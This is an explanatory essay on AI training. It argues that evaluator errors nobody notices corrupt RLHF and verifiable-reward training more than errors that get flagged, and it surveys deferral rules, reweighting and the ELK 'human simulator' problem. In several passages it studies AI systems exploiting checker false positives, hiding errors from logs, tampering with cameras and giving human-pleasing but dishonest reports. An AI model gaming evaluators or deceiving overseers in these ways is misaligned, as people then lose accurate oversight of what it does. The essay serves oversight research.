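# Why unrecognized evaluator incompetence is more dangerous for AI training than recognized incompetence

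## What evaluators know about their limits, and how their judgments train a model

Developers train language models partly on judgments of the models' own outputs. An *evaluator* judges an answer, and training then makes similar answers more or less likely. The evaluator can be a person, a second model, or a short program that compares a final answer with an answer key. A *label* is the judgment the evaluator records for one item, such as a score, a preference between two answers, or a pass.

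One argument in AI safety is that the mistakes evaluators don't notice do more harm than the ones they do. An annotator who realizes they cannot follow a mathematical proof can skip it or pass it to a mathematician. If the proof is flawed and the annotator confidently misreads it as valid, they will mark it correct, and that mark will go into the training data with the same weight as accurate ones.

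### From a judgment to a changed model

The best-known way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind the first ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three stages that go back to OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. Developers first take a model that only continues text and train it on carefully written examples to answer questions. Next, people compare answers and mark the better one, and developers use these labels to train a *reward model*, a second language model that predicts, as a single number, how much the evaluators would like any piece of text. Developers then repeat a cycle in which the model in training, which researchers call the *policy*, produces a batch of answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make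 high-scoring answers more probable.

People judge answers before the training loop begins. During the loop, the reward model scores many answers that no person reads, so a habitual error in the annotators' labels can affect outputs very different from the ones they saw.

A newer recipe drops the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Lambert and his co-workers coined in 2024, a program does the scoring: it extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, or runs the policy's code against a set of tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in such programs, write out the arithmetic of GRPO, the algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek paired with this kind of reward. The policy produces a group of *G* answers to one prompt, the checker gives answer *i* a reward *r* of 1 or 0, and the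 algorithm computes an "advantage" for each answer:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s + \epsilon}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward in the group and *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread around the mean. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of the others. If two of the eight answers in a group pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The formula has no term for whether an answer is correct, so a wrong answer that passes also gets about +1.73.

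A checker can reject a correct output (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). For example, a program that compares strings of characters may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite work in which language models acting as judges approved a response consisting of a single colon. They point out that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

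### Why judging gets harder

Both recipes depend on an evaluator who can tell good output from bad, which becomes harder as models improve. Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the difficulty of making good use of limited human oversight, so the bottleneck was people's time. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were defining it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, where more time may not help. The 2026 paper finds progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

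Part of the difficulty comes from the work being judged. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. On others, human judgment is systematically flawed, and they place much of AI safety research in that group. They also expect more capable systems to produce more elaborate work, which takes more skill to check.

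Evaluators may also lack access to the facts they need to judge correctly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams its camera and laser-scanner readings to a human operator. The operator receives the same data as the AI system but cannot interpret the laser points, so the operator may have a much worse idea of how far away an object is.

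Measurements support some of this. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), people evaluating machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors. Gupta and Joshi report that an automatic checker without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. This result comes from a single checker tested outside training, and they treat the same decline in checkers with a key as a hypothesis.

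### Four cases

The harm done by a failure of judgment depends partly on whether anyone can see the failure. A *flag* is a signal that the evaluator's judgment of a particular item should not be trusted. The evaluator may be competent or incompetent to judge an item, and the judgment may be flagged or unflagged, which gives four cases.

| | No flag on the item | Flag on the item |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluator can judge the item** | Sound label, which training uses as intended | False alarm: a good label goes to review or to waste |
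| **Evaluator cannot judge the item** | *Blind spot*, wherever the label is wrong | *Recognized gap* |

An evaluator's blind spot contains only the items it judges wrongly without flagging them, since an evaluator out of its depth will sometimes be right by luck. A program or judge model "recognizes" a gap only in the sense that it produces a signal that correlates with its errors. A checker that returns only 1 or 0 cannot do this, so all its mistakes go unflagged.

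Bowkis and colleagues make the same distinction for whole research programs. Researchers trying to make the next AI system safe might find no solution and know they have failed, or they might produce convincing results that contain critical errors and believe they have succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues devote their paper to the second outcome.

What about an evaluator who is modest in general and has no idea where the errors are? Suppose she labels 1,000 proofs and knows from past audits that about 5% of her labels are wrong. She cannot point to any of the 50 bad ones, so none of them carries a flag and all 50 stay in the blind spot. Writing "5% doubtful" on every item would change nothing, because a mark that every item carries does not separate any of them from the rest. The GRPO formula makes the point exactly: multiply every reward by 0.95, and the mean and standard deviation shrink by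 the same factor, so that, ε aside, the advantages come out as before. (Some work on debate between AI systems starts from just this kind of evaluator, with a limited share of errors in unknown places.)

Knowing her error rate would help more if she also knew where her errors were concentrated. Suppose the audits show that 40 of the 50 errors are among the 100 topology proofs. Flagging those 100 leaves 900 labels with 10 errors, or about 1.1%. Flags are useful to the extent that errors are more common among flagged labels than unflagged ones. Even without flags, knowing the overall error rate may persuade a developer to pay for better labels or trust the finished model less.

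Three other kinds of bad or contested label can look like blind spots. One is the slip, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. Like a blind spot, a slip leaves a wrong label without a flag, but the same annotator would probably get the item right the next day. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if its probability depends on some other property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. Blind spots produce systematic errors. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online discussion, starts from a passage in the "List of Lethalities", a catalogue of reasons to expect AI alignment to fail, that describes human raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable".

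Dishonest labelling is a different problem, because the evaluator knows the label is poor and submits it anyway. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that employers often pay evaluators per example, which rewards cutting corners. Dishonest labelling may affect the model in the same way as a blind spot, but the remedy lies in pay, audits and the design of the labelling form. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option shifted people's answers dramatically. When a labelling form lacks that option, honest annotators will sometimes submit labels that look confident even though they know they can't judge the example.

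The third is disagreement about values, in which perhaps nobody is wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues describe annotators who define "helpful" differently, some as informative, others as emotionally supportive or actionable. They also find that some ratings don't reflect a stable view. In two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. An evaluator can have a blind spot only where there is something to be wrong about, so the argument applies most clearly to proofs, code and factual claims, and only loosely to matters of taste. Ghafouri and colleagues' tests for inconsistency would not find blind spots, since an evaluator can be wrong in the same way every time.

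Plato similarly distinguishes two sorts of ignorance in *Laws*. Simple ignorance causes lighter offences. Double ignorance, in which a person also thinks he knows, causes great crimes in the powerful but only the errors of children and old men in the weak. Plato's *Sophist* traces all the mistakes of the mind to thinking that one knows what one does not. Its speaker recommends cross-examination as the cure, because no one who thinks himself wise is willing to learn what he believes he already knows.

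### The argument in four premises

The argument about training runs as follows.

1. Developers can act on a recognized gap. They can send the item to a better evaluator, put off the decision or leave the item out.
2. A confident mistake enters training as good data. The algorithm receives the label and nothing else, so a wrong pass pushes the policy as hard as a right one.
3. Optimization moves the remaining errors into the blind spot. Errors that the evaluator catches score badly and become rarer, while errors that it misses score well and become more common.
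4. Nothing prompts a correction. A flag gives someone a reason to look again, whereas a confident mistake produces the same good scores as real progress.

From these it follows that, between two evaluators who fail on the same items, the one who does not notice does more harm.

Premises 1 and 2 alone support the modest claim that a wrong label usually does more harm than a missing one. Premises 3 and 4 make the difference grow as training goes on, and most of the dispute is about them. A version of premise 3 appears in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which warns that a model with a careless evaluator might learn solutions that look good but are systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes to concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. On premise 4, they grant that science usually corrects its errors by building on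 results and finding that some fail, and that this works well in physics. But they worry that an overconfident verdict on an AI system's safety could lead to its release before anyone finds the mistake.

The argument only compares recognized with unrecognized incompetence, and even an evaluator with no blind spots would not guarantee a safe model. Friedl and colleagues prove that training on feedback about behavior alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even when all the feedback is correct. The system may instead learn to give whatever answers people would judge true, and it would behave like an honest system until it met a question that people judge wrongly.

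One of critics' two main replies is that errors average out, because over thousands of labels mistakes in one direction cancel mistakes in the other, and the policy still learns what the evaluators mostly get right. On this view, a confident mistake need not do lasting damage. The argument is stronger the more random the errors are. Gupta and Joshi's survey partly supports it. In the studies they reviewed, random errors mostly slowed learning, but false positives that the policy could learn to trigger sometimes halted training or ruined the model.

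The other reply is that adversarial checks can find the errors. A developer can train a second model to attack the first one's outputs and show the evaluator its objections, much like the cross-examination in Plato. Where this works, the evaluator recognizes some gaps in their competence that they had missed, and premise 4 fails for those items. But the method needs an evaluator who can tell sound objections from spurious ones on the same items they have already judged confidently and wrongly.

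## What can be done with a gap the evaluator recognizes

Premise 1 is that developers can act on a flag. A flag lets them do something other than train on the evaluator's guess, and it is useful if at least one alternative does less harm than the errors it prevents.

### Better judges and more evidence

The most direct response is to send the item to a better judge. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with two judge models. JEV, a cheap commercial model that returns only a probability for each possible verdict, compared pairs of answers. Li and colleagues accepted its verdict when the probability reached 0.9. Otherwise they sent the pair to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which costs 277 times as much per judgment, and used its verdict.

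They fixed the threshold on 96 pairs and then applied it to 1,610 others with known answers. The rule escalated 31.5% of the pairs, which contained 85% of JEV's errors. Accuracy rose from 90.9% for JEV alone to 93.4%. This was slightly better than using GPT-6 on every pair, which scored 92.5%, and cost 41% as much. The combination could beat GPT-6 because the two models make partly different mistakes. By these figures, JEV had been wrong on only about a quarter of the escalated pairs, so escalation was worthwhile even though most of the flags were false alarms. Nobody trained a policy on the resulting labels, so the experiment measures their accuracy but not their effect on training.

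A flagged gap can also be a reason to give the same judge more evidence. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had small language models decide, without an answer key, whether answers to factual questions were correct. When a verdict was too uncertain, their system ran a web search and asked the judge again with the results in its prompt. If the new verdict was still too uncertain, the judge abstained. They chose the uncertainty thresholds using items with known answers, to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a target.

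With a target error rate of 20%, searching raised the share of items that one judge could settle from 7% to 82%. But on 14–29% of items, the search results made the judge less certain. Stricter targets were much harder to meet. At 5%, no judge settled more than about 2% of the items in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. A 20% target also allows one in five accepted verdicts to be wrong without being flagged.

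People can escalate in the same way. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to mark answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect, or to abstain if an answer was outside their expertise. Two physicians rated most of the questions. If their ratings left any answer without a majority, a tenth physician rated that question too.

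### Ties and omissions

If no better judge is available, the developer can record a tie or leave the item out, and these choices affect training differently. A reward model typically turns the difference between two answers' scores into a probability *P* that the evaluator prefers answer A. Training then changes that difference in proportion to *y* − *P*, where *y* is 1 for a vote for A, 0 for a vote for B and 0.5 for a tie.

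Suppose A really is better and the reward model already gives this a probability of 0.8. A mistaken vote for B pushes the difference between their rewards the wrong way with a strength of 0.8, a tie pushes it the wrong way with a strength of 0.3, and an omitted item doesn't push it at all. A tie is the right label when an evaluator understood both answers and found them equally good, but it is a poor way to record "I can't tell". Omitting the item avoids the wrong push but can bias the training data, since the items that evaluators skip are rarely a random sample.

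### When deferring pays

Escalating a case takes money and time, and omitting it loses a training example, so an evaluator needs a rule for when to defer. The standard rule comes from C. K. Chow. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Abstention* (2025) cites Chow's 1957 paper on character recognition and a 1970 paper.

Let a wrong label cost 1, a right one 0, and a deferral *c*, whatever happens to the item afterwards. If the evaluator's best verdict has probability *p* of being right, she expects to lose 1 − *p* by judging and *c* by deferring. She should judge when

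$$1 - p \le c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p \ge 1 - c.$$

With *c* = 0.2, she should judge only when her chance of being right is at least 80%. At 90%, judging has an expected loss of 0.1, compared with 0.2 for deferring. At 70%, judging has an expected loss of 0.3, so deferring reduces the loss by 0.1. At exactly 80%, the two losses are equal. She doesn't need a precise estimate of her chance of being right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, for this value of *c*, a probability of 0.88 leads to the same decision as one of 0.96.

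The cost of 1 for a wrong label is only a unit. If a wrong label did ten times as much damage and deferral cost the same, *c* would be 0.02 and the threshold 98%. The cost of deferral can also differ from item to item, as it does in the version of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). This suits real labelling, where a topologist's time costs more than most annotators'.

Suppose an evaluator is 95% sure of her verdicts on some class of proofs but right about only 40% of them. She expects to lose 0.05 per proof by judging and 0.2 by deferring, so she never defers, and she actually loses 0.6 per proof. Someone equally bad at these proofs who knew it would defer and lose 0.2. (If the only verdicts are "valid" and "invalid", an evaluator who knew she was right 40% of the time could also reverse all her verdicts, but she would still lose 0.4 per proof.) The advantage of knowing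 shrinks as *c*, the loss from deferring, rises, and once *c* reaches 0.6, deferring is no better than relying on her original verdicts.

Chow's rule therefore depends on accurate probabilities, and his derivation assumed that they were known exactly. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites later work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does not perform well when the probability estimates contain significant errors.

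Developers can avoid relying on the evaluator's own confidence by using *learning to defer*, in which they train a second program, called a rejector, to decide for each item whether a model or an expert should judge it. The loss is 1 whenever the chosen judge gets the item wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) covers the case of several experts. An earlier method, which *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) criticizes, estimates how uncertain the model and the expert each are and picks the surer one, so it fails when a confident judge is mistaken. A rejector that learns from past mistakes can flag items the judge would not. But it needs examples with known right answers, and it can learn only the kinds of error those examples contain.

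### Describing the flaw to the model

Sometimes a developer knows how its labels go wrong, but nobody can supply better ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) uses that knowledge to describe, in each training prompt, the evaluator whose feedback the model is about to receive, so the model can learn what different evaluators reward. After training, the prompt describes a better evaluator than any of these, in the hope that the model will behave as that evaluator would want.

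In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a small Llama model on politically slanted responses, each labeled with its slant, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then tested it under a new label, "unbiased". A judge model rated its treatment of opposing political requests even-handed 64.8% of the time. Training on the same responses without labels gave 49.8%, and shuffling the labels gave 49.4%, so the extra text alone did not help. The original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels recovered a little under half of the lost even-handedness. Harris and colleagues call the result directional, partly because the judge and the model that wrote the training responses both belong to Anthropic's Claude family.

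Their other experiment was about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. A model had to tell a user whether their answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. It earned 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for approving one, where *s* varied between 0.5 and 1.5 and represented how much the evaluator favored agreement. Since *s* averaged 1, a model that could not see it earned as much, on average, by approving wrong answers as by rejecting them. A model with a label showing *s* could learn to reject wrong answers when *s* was below 1.

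With a test label of 0%, lower than any in training, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without labels. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, of which six learned to follow the label and three remained sycophantic.

Harris and colleagues discuss the objections that developers may describe the evaluator inaccurately and that the model may disregard a description of an evaluator that has never existed. They reply that describing feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback. That seems plausible for a known bias, but in both experiments they had built the flaw themselves and could describe it exactly. Developers can't describe a flaw that nobody has noticed.

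### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

Another method leaves the evaluator's mistakes in the data and changes how the learner interprets them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate it with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball. Ordinary training would then reward the hand for hovering there. If training accounts for the evaluators' belief that they saw a grasp, it can treat their approval as a reward for grasping instead.

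Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had already worked out the mathematics. An evaluator sees only some observation *o*, such as a log file, and forms a belief *B*(*s* | *o*) about which course of events *s* produced it. Her judgment reflects the average value of the possibilities:

$$V(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Here *G*(*s*) is how much the course of events *s* is worth to her. Ordinary RLHF treats *V*(*o*) as the value of what actually happened. A belief-aware learner takes *B* as given and looks for a *G* that would produce her judgments.

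Lang and colleagues tested this on toy problems in which an agent installs software and can hide error messages from the log. They simulated the evaluator, so they knew her beliefs exactly. The ordinary method found the best policy in none of the four cases, and the belief-aware method found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback there was compatible with more than one set of values. The same ambiguity caused the one failure. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent tried to hide errors, so the evaluator's judgments determine only the average value of the two, which isn't enough to learn that hiding is bad. When the feedback does determine the values, they prove that small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the result.

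Lang and Forré show that an evaluator may need to notice a flaw only once for a learner to correct the scores she gave when she missed it. Suppose she gives a block of valid code a score of 2 without noticing its security vulnerability. If she never notices a vulnerability in any block, her scores fit any opinion about vulnerabilities, including that they are good. But if she notices one in another valid block and scores that block −3, the difference shows that she deducts 5 points for a vulnerability. A learner that knows she missed the earlier one can then change that block's score from 2 to −3.

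She can therefore miss many vulnerabilities as long as she catches some, but the learner must know which ones she missed, and she must sometimes catch every kind of flaw that matters. Lang and Forré suggest using a large language model's internal representations to stand in for the evaluator's beliefs, but leave the testing to others. The relevant beliefs may include how capable she thinks the agent is, as well as what she thinks happened, since a short drive along a cliff edge looks better to someone who trusts the driver. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) found that people's preferences shifted when the researchers changed how capable people believed the agent was.

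### What the premise needs

Flags help only if they fall on real errors often enough. By Chow's rule, flagging an item reduces the expected loss only if its label has more than a *c* chance of being wrong, where a wrong label counts as a loss of 1 and a flag as a loss of *c*. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the evaluator flags 100 at random. With *c* = 0.2, the flags add a loss of 20 and prevent a loss of about 10, so the total is worse than with no flags.

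JEV's flags were far better than random on most tasks but less reliable in predictable cases. Its confident verdicts were wrong 7.9% of the time when the wrong answer was more elaborately written, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. On general prose with no reference text, its confidence averaged 0.91 but did not help predict its errors.

Some judges rarely flag gaps in their competence. In the medical study by Philipp and colleagues, physicians abstained more often on questions they found harder, while seven of the nine judge models abstained in at most 0.51% of evaluations. This does not prove the models were overconfident, since the best one agreed with the physicians' consensus almost as well as individual physicians did. But when such a judge is wrong and doesn't flag it, the developer gets no warning, as with any other blind spot. Some evaluators even become more confident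 as they go wrong.

Escalation also requires a better evaluator. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult problems, GPT-6 made 15 of the 75 errors that JEV made. If a flagged item goes to a judge who confidently makes the same mistake, it comes back with a wrong label and no flag, and the recognized gap becomes an unrecognized one. The second judge's errors should therefore count toward *c*. If specialists would get 30% of the flagged items wrong, *c* is at least 0.3 even without their fees. Without a better evaluator, the developer can still omit the item or wait, and the advantage of recognizing the gap is then the difference between having a wrong label and having none.

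Finally, someone has to act on the flag. Badshah and colleagues' system marks items for human review, but they did not implement the review, so those items dropped out. Deferring may also cost an annotator who is paid per completed example much more than it costs the developer. If her cost exceeds 0.5, she will never defer on a valid-or-invalid question, because her best guess always seems at least 50% likely to her. And if a developer collects flags but trains on the guesses anyway, the policy receives the same update as it would from a blind spot. The flags are then useful only for finding the doubtful labels later and retraining without them.

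## What excluding flagged items costs

If nobody available can judge an item, the easiest response is to leave it out of the training data. But the finished model will still be given items of that kind, and the wrong labels that nobody flagged stay in the data.

### Unlabeled outputs still get scores

If a comparison is left out of a reward model's training data, the reward model still scores similar outputs later. When the policy writes long proofs and annotators labeled none, the reward model scores them by extrapolating from the proofs that annotators did label.

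Suppose annotators can follow only short proofs, and valid short proofs also tend to be neatly laid out. A reward model could then learn to reward validity, neatness or some mixture, since each predicts the labels. A long proof may be neat but invalid, and neatness is easier to produce than validity. The annotators declined to judge long proofs, but the reward model still gives a confident-looking score to every one the policy writes.

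A cautious reward model would give nearly equal scores to answers it has no basis for ranking. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models separated two answers about as decisively when annotators disagreed about them as when they agreed, which gives some reason to doubt that reward models are this cautious. Those models had learned from the annotators' combined votes, so the experiment does not measure how they score outputs that nobody labeled. Still, if their scores don't reflect disagreement among annotators, it would be surprising if those scores reflected uncertainty about outputs the annotators never saw.

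Developers who use a checking program can drop a flagged prompt entirely, so that no answer to it gets a score. In GRPO, this has the same direct effect as giving every answer in the group the same reward, which makes all the advantages zero. But training on other prompts changes the same parameters, so the model's answers to the dropped prompts change too, and no evaluator checks them. Scoring unjudgeable answers as failures is worse because it marks correct answers as wrong. The policy can then learn to avoid whatever causes the rejection. Gupta and Joshi report that one policy learned to answer in Chinese when its checker rejected English.

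### Data missing not at random

The bias from exclusion depends on why items go missing. Statisticians classify the reasons using a scheme that goes back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Data are *missing completely at random* if nothing about an item affects its chance of going missing. They are *missing at random* if that chance depends only on recorded information, as when an annotator skips half of the long proofs and every proof's length is known. They are *missing not at random* if the chance depends on the missing value itself, even among items that look the same on record.

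Excluding flagged items can easily bias the reward model even when every remaining label is correct. Suppose 100 proofs look alike to the reward model, but 50 are valid and 50 are flawed. The annotator can usually confirm a valid proof, but a flawed one often confuses her, so she flags it. She labels 40 valid proofs and 20 flawed ones, all correctly. Two-thirds of the labeled proofs are valid, compared with half of the original 100, so the reward model will overestimate the chance that a proof of this kind is valid.

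A developer can't detect the problem from those 60 labels alone, because they would look the same if two-thirds of the proofs were valid and she had skipped 40 at random. A developer who knew that she labels 80% of valid proofs and 40% of flawed ones could correct for it by weighting each valid label by 1/0.8 and each flawed label by 1/0.4, which gives 50 of each. Learning those percentages requires correct labels for a sample of the skipped proofs. If she skips every long proof, weighting can't help, because there are no labels for long proofs to weight.

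Excluded items can also contain information that easy ones lack. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drew four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each from human judgments about summaries. One set contained the comparisons with the highest agreement between annotators, one those with the lowest, one a spread across the whole range, and one a random sample. They trained a reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other comparisons. The model trained on the full range of agreement was the most accurate, and the one trained on low-agreement comparisons was clearly the least accurate.

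Gooding and Mansoor also compared each reward model's scores with expert ratings. For relevance, meaning the choice of important content, the correlation was 0.74 for the model trained on the spread and 0.51 for the one trained on the high-agreement set. For coherence, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.35. The high-agreement model did better on factual consistency, where the correlations were 0.35 and 0.75. They argue that annotators agree most readily when one summary is much worse than the other, so those pairs risk teaching superficial differences.

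The results suggest that a reward model trained only on comparisons everyone finds easy misses some of the subtler qualities, and that one trained only on hard comparisons performs worst. However, the experiments covered only summarization, and a split vote is not the same as a flag.

### A thousand items

Suppose an evaluator labels 1,000 items. She is competent on 700 of them and gets 5% of those wrong through slips. She flags another 200 that she cannot judge, and half of her guesses on those are wrong. The remaining 100 belong to a class she wrongly believes she understands, so she flags none of them and gets 60% wrong.

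| Group | Items | Wrong labels | Wrong labels after exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competently judged | 700 | 35 | 35 |
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Misunderstood, not flagged | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **195 (19.5%)** | **95 of 800 (11.9%)** |

Excluding flagged items cuts the error rate from 19.5% to 11.9%, but it also changes which kind of error is most common. The same 60 wrong labels in the blind spot make up 31% of all errors before exclusion and 63% afterwards. Most of the remaining errors are therefore ones that nobody suspects, and a developer who looks for unresolved flags will find none.

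The 11.9% describes the data set. What matters for training is how often the reward model is wrong about everything the policy produces, including outputs like the 200 excluded items. Suppose the reward model reproduces the evaluator's labels on the other 800 and errs on a fraction *e* of the excluded kind. Its error rate over all 1,000 is then

$$\frac{95 + 200e}{1000}.$$

If the reward model's error rate on the excluded items, *e*, is 0.5, its overall error rate is 19.5%, the same as if the developer had trained on the guesses. If *e* is 0.25, the overall rate is 14.5%. If *e* is 0.6, which could happen if the reward model has learned a misleading shortcut, the overall rate is 21.5%, which is worse than training on the guesses. To get 11.9% overall, the reward model would have to be right about 88% of the time on items the evaluator could not judge. Routing the 200 items to a specialist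 who gets 10% of them wrong would leave 115 wrong labels in 1,000, a label error rate of 11.5%, and the training data would still cover those items.

The value of excluding flagged items depends heavily on *e*, how well a model extends what it learned from judgeable items to the rest.

### Two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a well-known report from the Alignment Research Center, analyzes that question. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond by operating the machinery of a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes camera footage and a proposed plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. Some plans lead to footage in which the diamond looks safe because someone has tampered with the camera. To predict that footage accurately, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering.

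The developers therefore add a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can't reliably answer these questions for the most complicated plans, so the developers train the reporter only on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. This excludes every case that people know they can't judge.

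Two different reporters fit such data. The *direct translator* works out what happened from the predictor's internal state and puts it in human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. On the easy cases people reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give identical answers and have the same training loss. When tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

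With perfect labels, a direct translator and a human simulator fit the training data equally well, so the outcome depends on which one the training process tends to find (its inductive bias). Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that this bias favors the direct translator. The predictor's picture of the world may be far more detailed than a person's. A direct translator has to specify how all that detail corresponds to ideas like "diamond", while a human simulator only has to reproduce a person's cruder reasoning, so the simulator may be simpler.

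Keeping even one mistake in the training data breaks the tie between the human simulator and the direct translator. If a person labels a case of hidden tampering "safe", only the simulator matches that label, so it has the lower loss.

The same comparison works for the 1,000 items. Assume that the direct translator is always right, that the human simulator reproduces every error that follows a pattern, and that nobody can predict the slips. After exclusion, the translator disagrees with 95 of the 800 labels and the simulator with 35, so the simulator leads by 60. Before exclusion, it led by 60 if the evaluator's guesses on flagged items were coin tosses, and by up to 160 if they followed a pattern. Exclusion therefore removes at most 100 labels from the simulator's lead, and the remaining 60 come entirely from the blind spot.

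Friedl and colleagues prove a stronger version. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training, and the way those mistakes arise is learnable, then every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. A robustly capable agent is one that acts optimally however the conditions in its environment shift. With error-free feedback, as noted earlier, that outcome is possible but not certain. Removing every learnable mistake therefore makes dishonesty in such an agent possible rather than certain, while removing only the flagged ones leaves it certain.

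Optimality is a strong assumption, and actual training falls short of it. An appendix to the 2021 report, on data errors, relies on this slack. Christiano and colleagues argue that if a training method favored the direct translator on perfect data, it would go on favoring it despite some small number of mistakes. They call this a margin of error. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the translator, for instance, an error rate well below one in 10,000 would be tolerable. They suggest several ways to stay within the margin:

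- Penalize an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than an alternative, so that arbitrary or uncertain judgments carry no weight.
- Train an AI critic to point out how a human judgment might be wrong. It does no harm if this often leaves the person unsure, provided enough confident judgments remain.
- Look for the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter's answers in confusing cases, then relabel them carefully or throw them out.

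The first proposal is another form of exclusion, and it works only on judgments the person doubts. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that only confident but wrong judgments cause trouble. In the 1,000-item example, those make up 7.5% of the retained labels, 750 times a margin of one in 10,000. Searching for influential examples could in principle find errors nobody suspected. But it works best when a few examples determine the result, and 60 errors with a common pattern may not stand out individually.

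Christiano and colleagues spend most of their report on inductive bias because they think data errors are more tractable, though they note that some other researchers see data errors as the core obstacle. If they had to act today, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that gives an alarming answer no human would have given is probably not simulating a human.

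### Training on easy items, testing on hard ones

The reporters are a thought experiment, but researchers have tested how models trained on easy problems do on hard ones, and the early results were encouraging. According to *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), Hase and co-workers found in 2024 that training on easy data did almost as well on hard problems as training on hard data. Sun and co-workers found, also in 2024, that reward models could generalize to hard problems even where language models trained directly on easy examples did not.

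Kordi and colleagues suspected that human ratings of difficulty had blurred the picture, and they measured difficulty by how language models perform. Using published results for thousands of models on six benchmarks, they fitted the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives the probability that model *j* answers question *i* correctly as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}},$$

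where θ is the model's ability and β the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the probability is one half. They sorted each benchmark into ten equal bins by β, trained models on correct answers from a single bin, and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped most on bins of similar difficulty, and the benefit shrank as the gap widened. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on neighboring bins, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the range upward. When the gap was large enough, models sometimes did worse than before training. The pattern held across seven models, although on grade-school math the Qwen models generalized moderately well and the Llama models mostly did not. For the 1,000 items, this suggests that *e* will be larger the more the excluded items differ in difficulty from the retained ones.

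A developer may lose less by excluding flagged items than the ten-bin experiment suggests. Training on one narrow band of difficulty is a much harsher restriction than leaving out the hardest fifth of questions. The questions that models found hard also had little to do with those that people rated as hard. Human evaluators flag what they find hard to judge, which may include many questions that a model finds easy.

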